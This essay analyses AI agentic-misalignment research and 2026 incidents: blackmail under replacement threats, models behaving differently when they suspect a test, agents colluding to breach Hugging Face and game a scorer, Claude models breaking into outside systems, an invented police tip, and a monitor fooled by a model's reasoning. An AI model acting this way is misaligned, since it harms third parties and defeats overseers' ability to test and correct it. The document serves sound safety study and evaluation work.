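Differences between models also suggest that a general habit of playing along can't be the whole explanation. With the prompt that led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4o did so in 15%, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. Their developers presumably trained all of them on stories about rebellious machines. Some of the models with low rates may not have followed the scenario. If they did follow it, training must have left them less ready to play the AI's role, or inclined to play it differently.

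The habit is therefore best counted as a standing disposition to take on roles, which leads to coercion only in some scenes. This changes the forecast for the hospital whose purchasing agent has just been overruled. The agent will probably accept the decision if the correspondence is dull. The risk of coercion is higher if the department is in the middle of a feud, with accusations in the inbox and a vote the next morning, even though the agent has no more to lose in that case.

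### The criticism that the dilemma was contrived

Another complaint is that the researchers designed the scenario to leave blackmail as the only option. They had a colleague fail to persuade the executive, put the chief executive and the rest of the board out of reach, and implied that the people next in line for the executive's job shared his views. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the study, includes a remark by Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, that it had taken hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The same prompts then worked on other companies' models without changes.

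The best-known critic was nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". In the exchange with Hubinger, nostalgebraist said the main objection was that the study never specified in what real situation a model would receive such messages, not that it lacked realism as such. Without that information, nostalgebraist argued, nobody can say whether the model's act would be wrong in that situation.

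Another participant focused on the moral question and read nostalgebraist as arguing that the behavior was not badly misaligned, because the researchers had built a thought experiment that made blackmail as appealing as possible. On this reading, many sane humans would do the same, and most ethical theories would approve. Publishing the result as misconduct was like putting a model in front of a runaway trolley, watching it pull the lever and announcing that AI can choose murder.

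Hubinger conceded to nostalgebraist that the settings were unrealistic, but said the researchers wanted an existence proof that a model trained to be harmless could still do something seriously harmful without being told to. He told the other participant that models also blackmailed when the researchers removed the goal conflict. He argued that the only motive left in that case was self-preservation, not a higher cause, and that this motive is fine in humans but frightening in an AI.

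Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. In the version with no goal conflict, the agent had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. The table gives blackmail rates for nine of the 16 models.

| Model | Threat of replacement and goal conflict | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
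| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

Hubinger's reply is convincing for Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini models. The critics are more convincing for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, because those models almost stopped blackmailing once they had no goal to defend. Hubinger also claims more about the motive than the study does. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others doubted that the replacement had the same priorities, as they had been told, or distrusted an executive who was having an affair. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning and doubts about the set-up.

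In the study's most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the agent could cancel the alert that would bring help. Claude Opus 4 canceled it in 65% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94%. Few people would defend this on moral grounds, whatever the executive's plans. But Anthropic admits that this scenario is also the least plausible, so it is the one that the story explanation fits best.

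nostalgebraist then rewrote the blackmail scenario to make it more like real office life. The company was now moving a product feature from Claude to OpenAI's o3, the schedule was less rushed and the staff behaved more professionally. Over 30 runs, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone once, although ten of the runs left out the affair and so offered little to blackmail anyone with. It accepted the change in only about half of them. In the others it leaked the affair to colleagues, for example, or made up technical reasons why the switch was unsafe. nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result, because the situation was one that Claude might plausibly meet.

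One line in the system prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted this line from one of the milder, rewritten versions of the scenario, none of the ten runs showed any sign of self-preservation. Ten runs are few, but this result would be unlikely if the true rate of resistance were still near one half. The original scenario still produced blackmail without the line, as Lynch also reported. So resistance in the milder version depended on a sentence that prompted the model to think about its own survival, while the original scenario had enough other pressure to produce blackmail without it.

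The study's purpose also attracted criticism. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results that are "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This explains why the researchers chose blackmail over something duller, such as a withheld email. It has no bearing on whether the models committed blackmail, but it is another reason not to treat the blackmail rates as typical.

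### What models say about being tested

The researchers also examined whether models recognized the scenario as a test. They added an instruction to the system prompt telling Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or in real deployment. In 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in real deployment 21.4% of the time. In the rest, it gave no verdict. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be evaluations and in 55.1% of those it judged to be real.

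The figures allow several interpretations because the model itself judged which runs were real. Many readers concluded that models misbehave when they think nobody is watching. But the model may have already been reasoning toward blackmail when it decided that the situation was real. And if it was continuing a thriller, it would naturally write that the events were real, since characters in thrillers usually believe that they are.

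The effect of the notice is better evidence, because the researchers decided when to include it. Even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate with the notice would have been just under 30%, compared with at least 86% without it. Raising the question of a test therefore made Opus 4 blackmail much less often, which suggests that the model seldom considered the question unprompted. A model that had recognized a test from the start and wanted to pass it should also have obeyed a plain rule, but Opus 4 still blackmailed in 37% of runs when the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

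Perry's doubting participants went the other way, giving stronger shocks on average than those who believed in them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may be slightly more likely to sabotage covertly when it suspects a test. In the 2026 laboratory scenario, it voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues found covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), but with so few runs the true difference could be 40 points in either direction. A comparison across models is more suggestive. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged covertly most often and also voiced suspicion most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash voiced suspicion in 5 of 20 runs and models from other companies in at most 2. Lynch and colleagues cannot rule out that Gemini 3.1 Pro did both because it recognized the scenario as a test.

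A model that doesn't mention being evaluated may still suspect it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and its successor Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified an evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Asking may have prompted some of the suspicion, but both models were asked the same question. Gemini may likewise have had suspicions that it never wrote down in some of its eight silent runs.

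### How awareness biases a measured rate

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognizing or suspecting that it is being tested, can make a measured rate too low or too high. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes itself to be in a test, and b the share of comparable real situations in which it does. Let r₁ be its rate of misbehavior when it suspects a test and r₀ its rate when it does not. Then

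measured rate = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

real rate = b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀

and the difference between them is

measured rate − real rate = (a − b)(r₁ − r₀).

Suppose that a model suspects a test in 60% of test runs and in 10% of real situations. If it misbehaves 5% of the time when suspicious and 25% of the time when not, its misbehavior rate will be 13% in tests and 23% in real situations. Evaluators worry about this case, in which the model behaves better when it suspects a test. If the 5% and 25% are swapped, the rate will be 17% in tests and 7% in real situations. A model might misbehave more when suspicious because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or because it thinks the weakness in the scenario is a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

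Awareness causes no bias if it doesn't change the model's behavior, or if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use. A high rate of awareness alone therefore doesn't discredit a test. The bias depends on r₁ − r₀, which developers report much less often than the awareness rate. The formula also assumes that the real situation matches the scenario in every other way, so it cannot correct for a contrived plot.

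### Claude models in late 2026

Estimates of evaluation awareness in recent models are high. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

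The author complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the choices. A model might report a problem more carefully or drop a plan to deceive its user because it suspects a test, and either case would count toward the 43%. Anthropic did comment on the effect for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, saying that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use but that the effects on behavior had so far been modest.

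*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) directly measures how Claude Fable 5.2 responds to being told it is in a benchmark, using a honeypot, a task that leaves a tempting opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, which lowers the odds of cheating by a factor of almost seven. It cut the rate of the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

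The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the findings very tentative. The sentence may also hint to the model that its conduct counts, whether or not it believes it is being tested. But Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some runs without the announcement, and if so, its rate when it suspected nothing would be above 34%. Other results in the same post also suggest this. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a honeypot benchmark, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A company that relied on the honeypots alone would have judged the model unusually honest.

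*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The model voiced suspicions of being tested so often that the evaluator judged its tests too unreliable to use.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Telling a model that it is being tested changes the prompt, and therefore the situation. Researchers can instead keep the prompt fixed and change the model's internal activity, a method called steering. Zhang and colleagues used it on conscientiousness, but it can also be used to weaken a pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary requests. If weakening that pattern removes only the model's suspicion that it is being tested, the change in behavior estimates the effect of that suspicion.

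It is difficult to check whether a model takes a situation as real. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that apparent signs of awareness may partly reflect the format of the prompt, because tests tend to look alike. One way around this is to build a model whose behavior in tests is known. Researchers trained a model to add type hints, labels that describe the data in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering this model toward treating the situation as deployment made it write fewer type hints. So steering can work, at least on a habit that researchers trained into the model.

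Results differ on other models. The same paper reports a 2025 finding by Abdelnabi and Salem that steering awareness changed safety-relevant behavior by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, misaligned behavior increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, so ordinary tests probably gave too favorable a picture of that model. However, most of the increase was in harmful compliance, meaning cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. This does not show that the model would have blackmailed or sabotaged more often on its own initiative.

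*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the subject. If the two models tested had been hiding a tendency toward self-preservation from examiners, suppressing their awareness of being tested should have increased it, but it did not in either model. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the self-preservation score was 33.2% without steering and fell to 22.4% and 27.0% with steering in opposite directions. Awareness cannot easily explain a drop in both cases. Either the scores are too noisy to show its effect, or steering disturbs the model in some general way that lowers the score. Steering in a randomly chosen direction with the same strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

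The same study measured Claude Haiku 4.5 without steering it. The model showed signs of being aware of the test more often than any other model studied (42.6%), and its self-preservation score was low (12.7%). It may have little tendency to protect itself, or it may hold back when it notices a test, and the researchers could not tell which. Haiku 4.5 had been trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, so it was better placed than most models to recognize one.

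## Incidents outside staged scenarios

In 2026, AI agents also harmed or intruded on people and companies that had no part in any experiment. Most of these agents were in evaluations that measured skills such as hacking and were not designed to tempt a model into misconduct. The incidents therefore give some idea of which pressures lead to harm when researchers haven't chosen the pressures themselves.

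### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the clearest case from ordinary use, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which makes this the closest real case to the blackmail in the 2025 study.

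The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions and tools for personal use. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The operator supervised it mostly through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

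The agent's personality came from a file called its "soul", which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down." The file also prohibited leaking private information or being an "asshole", and it contained no instruction to carry out an attack. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line first appeared.

No outside investigator has established the motive. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. The code submission, the attack and a later apology fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But outsiders cannot verify the operator and have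 no record of what the agent did beyond the code-sharing site GitHub. If the operator did order the attack, it was deliberate misuse and doesn't bear on either explanation. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so outsiders cannot connect the post to any one model's training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this channel. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts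 AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers and private data.

METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' motives with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, and that stealing answers mattered less. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but the benchmark's published paper led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked a company to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

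According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A researcher told METR that training had taught these agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may also have taken other agents' requests as instructions. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, lists less common reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or obtaining credentials that others could use.

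Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, to gather information for the rest. The agents who recruited them looked for volunteers who had little budget left, or who had no prospect of passing because they had already seen their flag. Such volunteering is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running, though the end of one run is a much smaller loss than the retirement of a model.

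METR's finding on motive has several weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not question the other model, an internal OpenAI model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The scope of their investigation excluded how the behavior arose in training and everything after July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report covers a longer period and that the company did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

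The 700 attackers also amount to far fewer than 700 independent subjects, because nearly all were copies of one model reading the same message board. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. This resembles the version of Milgram's experiment in which two fellow teachers urged the participant on, except that here the agents in both roles were mostly copies of one model.

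### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four occurred during hacking evaluations built by the same partner company. The models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

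The earliest case, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own access to the target and tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it broke into an outside company's machine and read one person's private information.

An internal research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model mistook neighboring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

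Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to find the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' records and altered some of them. This happened in four runs.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its target by publishing a harmful software package that the target would install. It tried dozens of ways to get past the checks on new accounts, including looking for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and all of them were probably run by security companies that scan new software. One company's system leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to enter that company's database.

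In July, Anthropic said that the first three cases it found were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the systems they attacked were simulated. It now considers that judgment too generous and says the models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear acknowledgment that the systems were real.

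The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet it had reached was real. With these signs, the share of replays in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still continued with the plan in about 45% of replays, the same as without them. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to have had little influence on its actions in these replays. When the researchers told it outright that the system was real, it dropped its original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The result also complicates research on evaluation awareness, because a model's written statement that it is being tested may be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway.

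Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on evidence that the company was real. The model had written that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It engaged with the company's system in 69% of replays of the original situation, and in 67% when the researchers added further evidence that the company was real. When a notice on the site said that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of that engagement was reading rather than altering or attacking. An explicit prohibition from the user reduced the rate to zero.

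Anthropic found no sign that any of the four models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it had done. METR has agreed to investigate the cases independently.

### What the search could miss

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. To save time, it left the search to an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth case in that set in August, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for traces of internet access. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

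The wider search makes it less likely that many similar break-ins remain undiscovered in those records, but it relied on one AI model to judge another's conduct. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, also based on Claude, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The search used a different system, but a similar weakness there would hide the cases in which a model's own reasoning had led it to misbehave.

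### A false tip and other actions on websites

In October 2026, Anthropic reported milder cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to obtain data that sites charged for. The restriction itself was the obstacle, and the models should have stopped there.

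In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved homicide had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, giving personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police said the tip went to spam and never reached investigators, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

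Nothing was blocking the model's task, and nobody had threatened or overruled it. It had to come up with something to do on a page that had a form. It most likely treated the form as part of an exercise and did not consider the people who would read the tip, though the published details do not establish a motive.

### The pressures in these cases

The table sorts the cases by the pressure on the agent.

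| Case | Setting | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Ordinary use | Obstacle: he rejected its code |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | Obstacle: impossible tasks |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluation | Obstacle: target out of reach, no way to quit |
| Internal research model | Evaluation | Obstacle: target shut down |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluation | Obstacle: flag not found |
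| Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | Obstacle: checks on new accounts |
| Workarounds on websites | Evaluations and internal use | Obstacle: restrictions and fees |
| False police tip | Evaluation | None apparent |

None of the published accounts describes a threat to replace the agent. Shambaugh did ask the operator to shut MJ Rathbun down, but only after the attack.

There was no clear goal conflict either. The matplotlib case comes closest, because Shambaugh, who had authority over the decision, rejected the agent's code. But he had authority over the library, not over the agent, and the agent's own operator still wanted it to submit code. If a refusal by anyone with authority counts as a goal conflict, this case is one, and it would be the closest real parallel to the hospital's overruled purchasing agent.

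These cases show that an agent can do serious harm even when nothing threatens its existence. A company that tested only for blackmail under threat of shutdown would have had little warning of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test and still sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic did not anticipate the break-ins from its pre-release tests either, because those tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

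Threats of replacement may still be harmful. An agent can react to a threat only if it learns of one, and probably few agents read about their own retirement while working. Most of the cases also come from hacking evaluations, where agents constantly meet obstacles and have the tools to break through them. The table might look different if companies had run thousands of agents in offices openly planning to replace them. Scenarios built around replacement are useful for studying that trigger, but they are a poor basis for judging an agent's safety in general.

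### What each explanation makes of the cases

A situationist can point to the conditions these agents worked under. Many had impossible tasks, most had been told to hack something, and the early Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit. Removing such conditions often stopped the behavior. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a command for ending a task that had become impossible and a promise of no penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. In replays from later in the run, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

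Mythos 5 also became harder to stop once it was under way. When the last thing it read was a reminder to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when three turns of its own activity had followed the reminder. The gradual increase in shocks may have had a similar effect on Milgram's participants.

But a conditional disposition would produce the same results. Anthropic's comparisons between models are better evidence that training matters. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the company's eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. In another simulation, modeled on the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor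 Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The evidence for a general habit of pushing through obstacles is more limited. Such a habit describes Mythos 5 well, which also tried to escape its restricted test environment in 59% of runs on ordinary software tasks. Other models were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of the software runs but did severe harm in only 27% of the hacking runs, while Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape. Across the eight models, the correlation between the rates of attempted escape and severe harm is about 0.22, or about −0.26 without Mythos 5. With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero, so the two kinds of misconduct may reflect separate, narrower habits. In these simulations, an automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, and models that called the environment fake were correct.

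Whichever description is correct, an ordinary obstacle can be enough to trigger the behavior. In the benchmark by Sehwag and colleagues, models also sometimes used the forbidden tool after the safe one failed, before any pressure message arrived. Unlike threats of replacement, broken tools, missing permissions and refused requests are part of almost any long job.

Developers also have a reason to encourage persistence, because customers want agents that finish their work. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the version trained without those tasks, which employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time. The company now believes leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider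 range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but the difference suggests that how an agent responds to a task it can't complete depends partly on whether training has rewarded it for stopping.

Some of the training records involve much more ordinary obstacles than a hacking exercise. In one simulated task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but could not find a card assigned to it. It noted that using a coworker's card without clear authorization could be financial misuse, then used the card anyway, reasoning that the environment was only a sandbox. Anthropic found harmful or dishonest acts justified this way in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, mostly in tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. An AI agent that handles purchasing for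 a hospital could meet the same obstacle if its own card were declined, and using a coworker's card there would charge a real person's account.

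## How likely the behavior is in real deployment

A hospital that uses a purchasing agent would like to know how often the agent will do something like charge a coworker's card. The answer depends on how often the agent's own card fails as well as on what the agent does when it fails. If every run belongs to exactly one kind of situation, the chance that a run contains misbehavior is

P = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + fₖrₖ

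where each f is the share of runs in which a kind of situation arises, and each r is how often the model misbehaves in it. A staged scenario gives an estimate of one r. The 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 is an r, and nobody has measured the f that belongs with it.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Share of runs | Rate of misbehavior | Incidents per million runs |
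|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of replacement, a secret to exploit, no milder option | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary obstacle, such as a declined card | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| Everything else | about 95% | 0.001% | 9.5 |

The total is about 60 incidents per million runs. Ordinary obstacles cause 83% of them and the dramatic scenario causes 1.5%, even though the model is 900 times as likely to misbehave in the dramatic scenario as when it meets an ordinary obstacle. The model almost never misbehaves during uneventful work, but there is so much of this work that it still produces ten times as many incidents as the dramatic scenario.

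Doubling a row's share or rate doubles its contribution. The dramatic scenario would have to arise once in 18,000 runs to cause as many incidents as the obstacles do. The blackmail rate in that scenario hardly affects the total, since a model that never blackmailed anyone would still cause 59.5 incidents per million runs. The misbehavior rate for obstacles matters most, and raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 50 incidents per million runs. That rate is hard to measure because a test of 100 runs would probably show no misbehavior at either level.

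The formula counts incidents but doesn't account for their severity. If one case of blackmail does as much harm as 100 misused cards, the dramatic scenario causes more harm than the obstacles. The expected number of incidents also depends on the number of runs. A hospital with 20,000 runs a year should expect about one incident a year, and a case of blackmail about once in 56 years. A developer whose models complete a billion such runs a year should expect 900 cases of blackmail a year.

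These averages hold even if incidents cluster, but a hospital might then have several quiet years followed by dozens of incidents in a week. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents joined in after reading the same message board. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that most AI companies have not explicitly discussed misalignment spreading between deployed agents. If it spreads, how often one agent misbehaves depends on what the others are doing, and tests of agents working alone will underestimate it.

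### Three forecasts from one test result

If the situation produces the behavior, the rate is high under strong pressure and close to zero elsewhere. The forecast depends mainly on how often the pressure arises, which a company can estimate from its own records. The hospital could count how often payments fail, how often someone overrules the agent, and whether the agent ever reads about its own replacement. Removing the pressure removes most of the risk; in the example, eliminating the obstacles would reduce the total from 60 incidents per million runs to 10. If the agent kept misbehaving at the old rate after the obstacles were gone, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

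If misbehavior comes from a broad trait, a model that blackmails under threat is more likely than other models to misuse a card, and removing one kind of pressure leaves many other occasions for misconduct. A low rate in one scenario is weak evidence that a model lacks such a trait, because the trait need not show in every situation. Suppose a model with the trait misbehaves noticeably in a fifth of all kinds of situations. An evaluator who tests one randomly chosen kind has an 80% chance of missing the trait, however many runs the test includes. With five kinds the chance falls to 33%, and with 20 to about 1%. Fifty runs in each of 20 scenarios are therefore much more useful for detecting the trait than 1,000 runs in one.

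For a narrow trait, the forecast depends on which real situations the model treats as the same kind. If the model in the table responds only to threats of replacement, its trigger arises in one run in a million. If it responds to anything that blocks its goal, the trigger arises in at least one run in 20, though the model would probably misbehave less often when the obstacle is mild. The model may group situations differently than a person would. For example, GPT-4o trained on poisoned fish recipes grouped a fishing trip, but not a road trip, with the recipes.

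An evaluator can change the blackmail scenario in small steps until the only pressure left is a declined card, and note where the misconduct stops.

### What zero cases can rule out

Often a test produces no misbehavior at all. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, makes that chance 5%:

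(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%. It takes 3,000 clean runs to lower that bound to 0.1%, the rate for obstacles in the example, and three million to lower it to one in a million.

In the AI laboratory scenario that Lynch and colleagues used, ten models never interfered covertly in 20 runs each. At 95% confidence, the true rate for any one of them could still be as high as about 14%. Pooling the 200 runs lowers this bound to 1.5%, but only for the average rate across the ten models.

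The bound also assumes that evaluators notice every case. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6/n. It covers only the kind of situation tested, so a million clean runs of the blackmail scenario would not bound how often the agent misuses a card. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the bound may not hold even for the same situation in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

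A test with no incidents can still be informative, because some prompts may have come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each prompt in a small sample produces the unwanted behavior, then estimates how high that probability would be for the worst prompt in a much larger sample.

The method relies on a pattern from extreme value statistics. Among the most dangerous prompts, −ln(−ln p) tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample and extend it.

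Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. If p is this rate, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by 1.5 again. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce the behavior about 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

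Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

Another of their tests is closer to the behavior of agents. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast what share of the full set would lead the model to prefer the misaligned answer, using small samples in which no prompt had done so. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. That is a large error, but a simpler statistical method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

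The researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer is different from sending an email. They assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample contained.

The method should work best for a tendency that varies smoothly from prompt to prompt, as a broad trait might. It could miss a narrow trigger. If one prompt in 50,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 900 has a 98% chance of not including it, and the worst prompts in the sample may be dangerous for unrelated reasons. Extrapolating from them would then miss the jump in risk that the trigger causes.

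### Replaying real conversations

A more direct approach is to test a new model on what people asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about its tool use. After the release, the researchers compared the misconduct rates they had forecast with those in real use.

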